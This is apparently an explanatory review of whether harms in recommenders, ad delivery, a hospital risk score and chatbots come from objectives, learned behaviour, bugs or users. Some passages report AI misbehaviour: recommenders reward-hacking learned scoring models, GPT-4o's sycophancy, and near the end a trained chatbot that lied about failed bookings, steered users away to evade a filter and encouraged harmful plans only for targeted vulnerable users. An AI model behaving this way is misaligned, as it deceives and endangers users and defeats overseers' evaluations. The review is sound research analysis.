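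The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison. Engineers kept the reward and the number of training examples essentially the same but changed where the examples came from. One model learned only from videos that the older system had recommended, while the other also learned from OneRec's own recommendations. The reward depended on how long people played a video compared with others of similar length, with a penalty for explicit dislikes. The table shows changes in the main app relative to the first version of OneRec.

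| Measure | Older system's examples only | With OneRec's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

Comments shifted by 11 percentage points although the reward didn't include them. On a platform where many comments are hostile, a change in training data could affect how much people quarrel even if the objective stayed the same. Kuaishou didn't report the content of the comments, so this is evidence of a learned side effect, but not evidence that it was harmful.

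In a separate test, the same report compared rewards based on users' reactions with rewards from a scoring model. Comments rose by 0.9% with users' reactions and 15.5% with the scoring model, for almost the same gain in time spent. The choice of reward had a slightly larger effect on comments than the choice of examples did, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

### When the objective is itself a learned model

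Many recommenders get their reward from another model that predicts what users will like. A recommender can then raise its predicted score without improving its recommendations, which engineers call reward hacking. The first OneRec report describes a slight case, in which one training method raised the predicted chance of a view by 5.61% compared with another but raised time in the app by only 0.04%.

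*OxygenREC-v2* (2026) explains why this happens. The scoring model learned from recommendations that an earlier system had made, so its scores become unreliable when the new system produces something unfamiliar. A system trained to get high scores will tend to produce recommendations that are scored too high. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a production test in which such training raised two engagement measures by 0.09% and 0.14%, neither a significant change. In a later week, a method that ignored the scoring model where it seemed unreliable raised the same measures by 0.43% and 0.35% over its own control group.

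Whether reward hacking counts as a fault in the objective depends on what "objective" means. The recommender pursued the score its engineers gave it, but they wanted it to raise actual viewing. The score differed from actual viewing because of errors in a model that had learned to predict viewing. If the objective is actual viewing, any harm from reward hacking comes from what the system learned. Reward hacking is probably the most realistic way for a modern recommender to learn something that nobody rewarded, but the damage in these reports is wasted effort, with no sign that users were worse off.

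### Political amplification on Twitter

Twitter's promotion of politicians' tweets is the best-known possible example of such behaviour in a deployed feed. When the company introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared that group with a sample of other users between April and August 2020. The study measured how much more widely the ranked feed spread tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries.

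In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Ranking generally amplified parties of the far left and far right less than moderate ones, which is some evidence against the idea that the system favoured extremes.

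Twitter's published formula gives no points for belonging to a party, but the gap could still come from the formula rather than from something the system learned by itself. A ranker that predicted every reply perfectly would favour the right if right-wing tweets drew more replies. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain the gap, but they leave the cause open. The cause of X's promotion of conservative posts in 2023 is also uncertain.

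When they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This can be true even though the parties differ as a whole, because a party's reach counts each person once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, every politician reaches 100 different people in the chronological feed, and ranking doubles that to 200. If the left's two politicians now reach the same 200 people, their party's total reach hasn't grown. If the right's two reach different people, their party's reach has doubled. Ranking amplified all four politicians equally in this example, and the gap between the parties came from how much their politicians' audiences overlapped.

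The comparison has other limits. As in the Facebook experiment, the chronological group still saw what others had found through ranking, so the measured effects are probably too small. Twitter had also used the differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system kept changing. To attribute the gap to the learned model, researchers would need to retrain Twitter's ranker on different data while keeping the objective's weights fixed, or check whether right-wing tweets got fewer replies than the ranker had predicted, and nobody has published either test.

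### Skewed data and small groups

A system can also learn a mistake from data that an earlier system shaped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old system had shown the worst item most and the best one least. A new system learned from those records without correcting for how often each item had appeared, so it recommended each item in proportion to its value times its past exposure. That product was 10 for both the best item (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10), so the system showed both equally rarely and favoured the mediocre ones. A standard correction recovered the best item without changing the reward.

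This feedback loop works against the objective, unlike the loop of angry replies, which produces more of what the formula rewards. YouTube has used corrections of this kind in its live recommender. The survey reports that they changed watch time by less than 1% in tests, but each test covered a single component, and watch time may not reflect what happened to less popular material. Such loops have more opportunity to form as retraining gets faster. *AIGQ* (2026), which describes a system that suggests searches on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, reports that daily updates based on users' clicks raised the click rate over a ten-day test.

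Prediction errors could also fall mainly on minority groups or speakers of less common languages. If a group makes up 2% of users and a model is wrong about them 30% of the time instead of 10%, its overall error rate rises only from 10% to 10.4%. A firm whose launch metric averages over all users could easily release that model. The fault would still lie in what the model learned, because more accurate predictions for the group would raise the model's score on its objective.

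There is little public evidence that recommenders in live feeds have learned harmful behaviour that their objective did not reward. The LinkedIn notification system that Roth and colleagues tested did underestimate one group, but that group was men. A closer example is Facebook's classifier, which missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence and so weakened a safeguard there. However, the classifier was separate from the model that predicted engagement.

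### When the code is wrong

Some harm comes from bugs rather than from the objective or anything the system learned. In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Heath (2022), in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, reported from an internal document that the feed had been promoting posts it should have demoted after fact-checkers reviewed them. Views of these posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, and the bug exposed up to half of all News Feed views to what the company called "integrity risks". Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, took the episode as a sign that Facebook couldn't control its own creation.

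A Meta spokesman told The Verge that the company had traced the cause to a software bug, which suggests that the system had not learned to misbehave. Futurism reports that the bug dated from 2019 and had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Facebook had chosen to demote these posts, but its code did the opposite. Correcting the code fixed the problem without new weights or a new model.

The spokesman added that the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". If so, a firm that relied on those metrics would have had little warning that its safeguards were failing. The extra views may also have affected what the system learned later, because people's reactions to the promoted posts would normally become training data.

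Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish a bug like this from a change of objective or a badly trained model, because all three can put more misinformation in the feed. A researcher who compared Facebook's ranked and chronological feeds that winter could easily have blamed engagement ranking. Facebook's own engineers, who had the code and the logs, took about five months to fix the problem, finishing on 11 March 2022 according to Business Insider.

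## How much of the harm comes from users, creators and networks?

Some harm would occur regardless of which score a platform chose or what its model learned, because people write cruel posts and others look for them. The formula in the second section leaves this harm out because it covers only the difference between the deployed feed and a baseline.

Suppose 6 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed are hostile, compared with 10 in the ranked feed. The objective and the model together account for 4 of those 10, and the other 6 would remain if the platform stopped ranking. Those 6 depend partly on users, but also on which accounts the platform agreed to host and on what creators have learned will get attention.

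### Data, algorithm and people

Hosanagar and Miller, in *Who Do We Blame for the Filter Bubble?*, attribute the results of algorithmic systems to the data a system learns from, the logic of its algorithm, and how people interact with it. They want anyone who proposes a change to say how it is meant to affect each one.

Their "algorithm" covers both the objective and the method of learning, so it merges the two causes that the earlier sections were meant to separate. Data and people are also hard to separate, because their data come from people. In their discussion of Facebook, the data are the articles a user's friends share, and in their own simulation, the data are users' tastes.

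Their main example is the filter bubble, the idea that personalization hides opposing views. The example relies on a Facebook study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, which followed news stories from sharing to clicking among 10.1 million American users who listed their political leaning on their profiles. The study counted a story as opposing a user's views if the people who shared it were mainly from the other political side. The table gives the opposing share of political and other serious news at each stage.

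| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If stories came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Stories that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Stories that appeared in the feed | 22% | 34% |
| Stories that the user clicked | 21% | 30% |

For liberals, friends account for 21 of the 24 points lost. For conservatives, friends account for half of the loss, and clicking matters more than ranking. Hosanagar and Miller conclude that Facebook's algorithm makes the filter bubble worse, but not by much.

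Bakshy and colleagues went further and wrote that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. Their estimates support this only for conservatives. For conservatives, ranking made an opposing story 5% less likely to appear than a like-minded one, and they were then 17% less likely to click on it. For liberals the figures were 8% and 6% respectively, so ranking had the larger effect unless choosing one's friends also counts as an individual choice.

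### Why the stages don't measure causes

The study observed each stage without changing any of them, and the drop measured at one stage depends on what the previous stage removed. Suppose a user's friends share 100 stories, 30 of them opposing the user's views. The user clicks on 10% of the like-minded stories and 10% of ten of the opposing ones, but would never click on the other 20. If the feed shows everything, the user clicks on seven like-minded stories and one opposing story. The opposing share falls from 30% to 12.5% at the clicking stage, so the whole drop is attributed to the user.

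Now suppose the ranker has learned this user's habits and leaves out the 20 stories the user would never click. The user still reads the same eight stories, but the opposing share falls to 12.5% at the ranking stage and stays there, so the whole drop is attributed to the algorithm.

Users don't act entirely by choice at the friends stage either, because Facebook suggests whom to befriend. Messing (2023) conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the 2015 claim ignored the possible influence of those suggestions and, more broadly, how a site's interface steers what people do.

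Messing also describes a larger study of Facebook in 2020. Liberals' and conservatives' news looked more segregated after ranking than before when the researchers classified whole websites, but ranking made no difference on average when they classified individual stories. Messing prefers the story-level result because a site such as YouTube hosts videos from both extremes, so classifying the whole site makes its most partisan videos look moderate. That seems right, although Messing used to work at Facebook and was defending a conclusion close to the 2015 one.

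Critics were suspicious of the 2015 study's framing because Facebook employed and funded the researchers. The researchers wrote that the company placed no restrictions on the work beyond its data policy and ethics review. In Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), Christian Sandvig accepted the numbers but read them as showing that the feed modestly increased selectivity. He called the comparison with users' choices an alibi, and likened it to a tobacco-funded study that finds smoking less dangerous than coal mining when the people studied are miners who smoke. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work without Facebook's data.

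Sandvig calculated that only about 4% of users stated a recognizable political leaning, which the study required for inclusion. The researchers' reply, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), put the figure at 25% of active American adults. The two percentages are probably shares of different totals. Either way, the people in the sample are likely to be more interested in politics than most users.

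It is also unclear whether seeing less opposing news is harmful. Hosanagar and Miller cite an experiment that paid Twitter users to follow an account sharing posts from the other party's politicians and opinion leaders, and the participants' existing views became stronger.

### Who watches extreme videos on YouTube

Studies of YouTube come closer to measuring harm. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. They used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

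| | Alternative | Extremist | Mainstream news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15% | 6% | 44% |
| Views from subscribers to that channel or a similar one | 92.9% | 84.7% | 62% |
| Views that began outside YouTube | 52.4% | 46.6% | 41.7% |

About 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching extremist channels. People who had expressed more hostility to women in a 2018 survey watched much more of both kinds of channel.

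Ordinary videos also got about 41% of their views from outside links, which makes the figures for those links less striking. Subscriptions set these audiences apart much more clearly.

Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These made up 0.01% of video visits and occurred for 3% of participants. The researchers treat the figures as a lower bound, and 3% of YouTube's audience would still be a lot of people.

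Subscriptions don't cleanly measure what people wanted before they used YouTube, because recommendations may have introduced them to the channels years earlier. X's ranked feed similarly led people to follow accounts that they kept following after they switched it off. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019 to promote less borderline content, and reported that watch time from recommendations of such videos fell by half. If that report is accurate, recommendations may explain little of the viewing in 2020 partly because YouTube had already changed its system.

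YouTube also continued to host these channels and shared advertising revenue with some of them. Those were the firm's decisions, but they were not part of the ranking objective or the learned model. YouTube could have hosted and paid the same channels even if it had shown videos in chronological order.

### Bots that follow the recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares users' choices with YouTube's suggestions. The study ran four automated accounts, or bots, for each of 125 real viewing histories. All four watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one.

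The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second test, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate person's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

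This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in early 2023 pushed passive viewers towards extremes. It is weaker evidence that preferences alone explain what people watched, because the real histories include videos that people found through recommendations. Suppose YouTube offers 20 videos, two of them far-right, and a user always picks one of those two. A bot that picks at random watches a far-right video only a tenth of the time. In the comparison, this difference counts as the user's preference, even though the user might never have found those videos if YouTube hadn't recommended them.

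The study also covered only desktop viewing and squeezed months of watching into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't test the recommender YouTube used before 2019.

Earlier research was less favorable to YouTube. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six of seven studies implicated the recommender in leading people towards extremist material. But when a bot with an extreme viewing history gets extreme recommendations, we can't tell what a similar person would have watched without them. The drift can also be tiny. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, the average slant of videos recommended to very right-wing bots rose from 0.77 to 0.79 as they followed the recommendations, on a scale that ends at 1.

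An experiment that changes the recommendations and lets real people choose avoids both problems. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* did this with sessions of up to five videos. After each video, one version offered three options from the same political side and one from the other, while another offered two of each. The effects on attitudes were limited, but a single session can't rule out slower effects.

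### Simulated users on a simple platform

Networks can also sort people into camps with little help from a recommender. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 artificial users. The language model GPT-4o-mini controlled each user's posts, reposts and follows, using a profile based on an American election survey.

After 10,000 steps, the users had formed partisan echo chambers. About 92% of ties were within a party (the index of cross-party ties averaged −0.84, where −1 means that all ties stay within a party). A tenth of the users held 75 to 80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan tended to have slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

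Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization. Their basic platform doesn't quite support this, because it filled half of each timeline with high-engagement posts from strangers, which is a crude form of recommendation without personalization.

The version that chose strangers' posts by date instead of popularity is a fairer test. Inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and inequality in reposts from 0.94 to 0.73, on the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one account has everything. Partisan sorting didn't fall, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. In this model, popularity ranking causes much of the inequality but not the partisan sorting.

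### Can language models stand in for people?

In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the same researchers, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), make a strong case against relying on such simulations. They point out that nobody can trace why a language model made a given choice, and that models often exaggerate stereotypes when they impersonate members of a group. For example, a simulated Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real one would. The models were also trained on research about echo chambers, so they may be repeating its findings rather than producing them independently.

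The simulation in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* adds to this worry. Its agents interacted freely and drifted into left- and right-leaning camps, until between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions in each system were between like-minded agents. The agents may have been imitating a real human tendency, but the experiment can't rule out that the drift is peculiar to the models.

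Some evidence points the other way. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) showed real posts from X to 13,835 LLM agents and added verified news to some of their feeds. The agents engaged with more news, as people had in a field experiment, and the two increases were similar relative to the amount of news added. However, the field experiment measured news watching, while the simulation counted likes, comments, reposts and follows.

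The largest effect in the simulation has not been checked against human behavior in this way. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed raised engagement with news to 1.62 actions per step, compared with 0.23 when two news posts appeared in random positions. This sevenfold difference may reflect how a language model reads a list more than how people scroll. Li and colleagues recommend using agents to choose which ideas to test on people, not to replace those tests.

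A simulation that doesn't use language models avoids these objections, though its users' behaviour is an assumption. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 agents, each with one of two fixed opinions, to 20 communities. In each round, an agent met ten members of its community and, if too few of them shared its opinion, moved to another community chosen at random.

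If agents leave an evenly mixed community only when none of ten others agrees with them, the chance of leaving is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1% a round. If they also leave when just one of the ten agrees, the chance is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, which gives each agent roughly a 42% chance of leaving within 50 rounds if the community stays evenly mixed. But each departure makes the remaining minority smaller and more likely to leave, so the communities end up almost completely segregated even though every agent would tolerate eight opponents out of ten.

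Showing agents more like-minded people reduced segregation in this model, because fewer agents became unhappy enough to leave. A personalized feed could therefore do less harm than an unranked one, at least where people can easily change communities.

Törnberg looked for the same pattern in a Reddit forum about men's rights. Users whose language was further from the forum's average were more likely to stop posting. In the most distant quarter, 20% stopped, compared with 13.5% in the closest quarter. They may have left for other reasons, such as losing interest in the topic. The model, like any simulation of this kind, shows that a mechanism is enough to produce echo chambers, but not that it produced the ones we see.

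### Why there may be no stable user share

The users' share of the harm would change with the algorithm, even if researchers could measure all three factors perfectly. Hosanagar and Miller show this by testing two recommenders on simulated users from two political groups, whose tastes either overlap or are polarized. The standard recommender suggests whatever is most popular among the ten users most similar to a given user. The other picks at random from what those ten users consumed, with popular items more likely to be picked. Two users are linked if they have an item in common, and the table gives the percentage of links that cross the political divide.

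| Users' tastes | Standard recommender | Randomized recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 44% | 47% |
| Polarized | 43% | 13% |

Polarized tastes reduce common ground by 1 point with the standard recommender and by 34 points with the randomized one, so how much of the division comes from users depends here on the recommender. The randomized recommender helps one population and badly hurts the other, so whether it is better depends on the population.

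Creators make the problem harder because they respond to the ranking. Suppose 2 in 10 posts are angry and a new ranking gives each angry post twice as many views as a calm one. Angry posts immediately rise from 20% of views to 33%. Creators notice and write more of them, until 5 in 10 posts are angry and they get 67% of views.

If researchers now switch a few readers to a chronological feed, the share of angry posts those readers see falls from 67% to 50%. By this measure, ranking accounts for 17 points and the people who write the posts account for the other 50. But 30 of those 50 points exist only because creators adapted to the ranking. If the platform had never introduced ranking, only 20% of the posts readers see would be angry.

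The publishers and parties that said they became more negative after Facebook's 2018 change were describing this adaptation, though we can't tell from their accounts how large it was. Hosanagar and Miller cite a mathematical model that includes creators' financial incentives, in which filter bubbles can grow stronger or weaker depending on the ranking design. Adaptation could therefore also help a platform, if creators found that calmer posts reached more people.

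Creators who have adapted to a ranking may not change back quickly. A creator who has built an audience on anger risks losing that audience by changing tone, even after the ranking stops rewarding anger. To measure the ranking's effect on creators, a platform would have to change it for most of a creator's readers at once, perhaps in only some countries, and keep the change long enough for creators to respond.

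## Has the cause been separated more clearly in other deployed systems?

It is hard to tell whether a feed's harms come from its objective or from what it learned, because outsiders rarely see the labels, the predictions and the outcomes together. Researchers have had better access to a score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They have also found ways to experiment on advertising platforms and chatbots. The hospital score is the clearest case so far, and the fault was in its objective.

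### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used commercial score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with roughly the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

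The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. At the automatic threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

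The model was reasonably good at its task, which was to predict the next year's medical costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score underestimated Black patients' costs by 3 or 4% relative to White patients', which is far too little to explain a 26% difference in illness.

The difference came from using cost to stand in for illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of costs will understate the needs of people who get less care. The developers had left race out of the model's inputs, but this didn't prevent the problem.

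The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
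| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients who were expensive and ill, so a developer comparing their accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label. But the share of Black patients among those identified was nearly twice as high with the last label as with the first.

The manufacturer checked the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

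The 26.7% from the retrained model is a better guide to what a change of label could achieve than the study's best-known figure, 46.5%. According to the abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, which would not be available to any model making the prediction, and it never gave a place to a sicker White patient.

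### How pure a case is it?

Among deployed systems, this is about as close as researchers have found to a failure caused only by the chosen objective. The original model predicted its label well for both groups, and changing the label removed most of the measured bias. Feedback loops are also less of a problem than in a feed, because a hospital records every patient's costs, whether or not the score selected that patient, while a feed records reactions only to the posts it showed.

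Even so, using cost as the label produced this gap only because Black and White patients received different care for the same illnesses. The harm therefore came from an interaction between the label and unequal care, like the interaction in the invented two-by-two experiment. Either equal care or a better label would have prevented it, but the label was much easier to change.

Doctors made many of the final decisions and could have corrected the score, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score levels would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9%.

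It is less clear whether the business goal was also at fault, or only the label. Predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a programme meant partly to save money, but such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable costs were a more suitable label. Switching to that label raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%, more than half of the increase achieved by predicting chronic conditions. Much of the bias therefore came from using a label that was a poor proxy even for saving money. Closing the rest of the gap might require the hospital to value health for its own sake.

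Ordinary checks may miss a fault like this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure. A developer has to compare the label with something closer to the real aim, which needn't take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that, in the same case, the AEquity method could identify the least biased label using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

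### The price of showing an ad to women

Advertising systems can also keep opportunities from people who would benefit from them, but for different reasons. Facebook fills each ad space through an auction, won by the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the advertiser's bid with Facebook's predictions of how people will respond. A group may therefore miss an ad because other advertisers bid more for its attention, or because Facebook predicts its members won't be interested.

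In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2018), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website that advertised information about science and engineering careers on Facebook in 191 countries. The website asked Facebook to show the ad to adults of both sexes, but Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Among people aged 35 to 44, it showed the ad 45% more often to men.

Women clicked on 0.167% of the ads they saw and men on 0.131%, which suggests that the system hadn't learned to stop showing women the ad because they ignored it. Women also used Facebook more than men did. The gap in how often men and women were shown the ad wasn't significantly related to women's education or employment in each country, but this test is weak. For each measure, more than half of the countries had no data, and the study counted them as scoring low.

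Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to price. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents, and the premium was highest for women aged 25 to 44. Advertisers may bid more for women because women are more likely to buy something after clicking an ad, as they were at one online retailer. The careers website set the same maximum bid for everyone, so it would have lost more of the auctions for women. It paid 12 cents a click for both sexes, which is consistent with this explanation because an advertiser with a fixed limit loses the more expensive auctions instead of paying the higher prices.

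On this account, the skew came mostly from competition among advertisers. Shops selling household goods bid up the price of reaching women, and the auction was set up to select the highest value. This could produce the skew without anyone intending it or any model learning a prejudice.

The argument has a gap, however, because the researchers couldn't see Facebook's predictions. If Facebook had correctly predicted that women would click more, the website's bid would have counted for about 27% more with women than with men, and other advertisers would have had to outbid it by more than that. Facebook's model may instead have underestimated women's interest, in which case part of the fault lay in what the system learned. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive, which seems right.

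They found the same skew on Google's ad network, Twitter and Instagram. It was largest on Instagram, where women saw the ad 1,560 times and men 9,595 times. Instagram was also the only platform where women seemed less likely than men to click, so learned predictions may have added to the effect of price. But the women's click rate there is based on only about four clicks.

### What Facebook predicted from a picture

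In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running the same ad for the same audience and changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. This is stronger evidence for the price explanation than Lambrecht and Tucker had, because the content of the ad stayed the same.

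The researchers then kept the budget the same and changed the content. They asked for the same audience each time, but a bodybuilding ad went to an audience over 75% male and a cosmetics ad to one over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour. Click rates for each sex hadn't changed significantly, so Facebook was probably not reacting to what viewers did.

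To check this, the researchers made pictures that were 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square in each ad, but software could still read the picture. Facebook delivered these ads in almost the same way as the visible versions. Among all American users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the hidden pictures stereotypically aimed at men and about 45% for those aimed at women.

The invisible pictures are a rare example of a learned error in a live system. Viewers couldn't see any difference between the ads, so they had no reason to respond differently. Facebook's classifier had presumably learned from pictures that people could see, and it applied the same associations to pictures they couldn't. Showing one white square mainly to men and another mainly to women couldn't have made either ad more relevant. The error did no obvious harm, since the researchers had designed the test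 to expose it.

The researchers also tested job ads, which matter more. They advertised 11 kinds of work to the same audience, with the same budget and at the same time. Facebook doesn't report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers built audiences from North Carolina voter records in which a viewer's region indicated race. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because all the ads faced the same competition.

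The results show that Facebook's predictions caused the differences in who saw each job ad, but not that the predictions were wrong. If men are much more likely to click on an ad for lumber work, even a perfect predictor would produce a similar skew, and the fault would be in an objective that rewards clicks regardless of who never hears about the job. If women would have clicked just as often, the fault would be in the model. An outcome test like the one Roth and colleagues used on LinkedIn could help settle which is true by checking whether women who saw the ad clicked more often than Facebook had predicted.

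Missing the science ad harmed women in much the same way as missing the lumber ad. A bigger budget would probably have brought the science ad to more women. But the lumber ad went overwhelmingly to men, even though the cashier ad had the same budget and went mostly to women. An auditor who measured only the share of women in each audience couldn't have told the two cases apart.

### The chatbot update that users liked

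Chatbots can also learn from their users' approval, which may make them sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for models that single-mindedly pursue human approval, often by flattering people or agreeing with them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

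OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts, much as engineers at X choose the ranking weights. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

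Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the metrics OpenAI uses in them include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in these tests. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its formula for meaningful social interactions by their effect on that metric.

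OpenAI's own rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the stated goal was sound and the reward departed from it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This is much weaker evidence than the hospital study. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and its account doesn't include results from removing only the new signal. Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so engineers couldn't tell from that which change was responsible.

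### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a reward based on approval in a setting they controlled. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it had learned to behave badly wherever bad behaviour won approval. In one setting, the booking system returned an error when the chatbot tried to book a ticket for a user. The user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

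In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. The researchers made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement, and gave that 2% backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave sensible advice to everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

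An average over all users would hide this behaviour, but the reward explains it well. The model could get the best score only by treating the two groups differently, and it learned to do so. The fault is therefore in the objective, as it was when simulated recommenders gained engagement by changing users' preferences. (Carroll worked on both studies.)

The attempts to prevent the behaviour are harder to classify. In one, a second language model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it began talking users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The chatbot was still rewarded for avoiding the error message, and it learned a way to do so that the filter allowed.

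Filtering produced a different result in the therapy and political conversations. It removed much of the openly harmful material and left mostly borderline cases, yet the trained model still consistently gave harmful answers. The model seems to have learned more extreme behavior than most of the remaining examples rewarded. If so, part of the harm came from how the model generalized, although the filter may also have missed some of the worst conversations.

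The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The researchers concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of reward can teach a chatbot, but not how many real users would reward it for encouraging harm.

### Competing for customers, voters and attention

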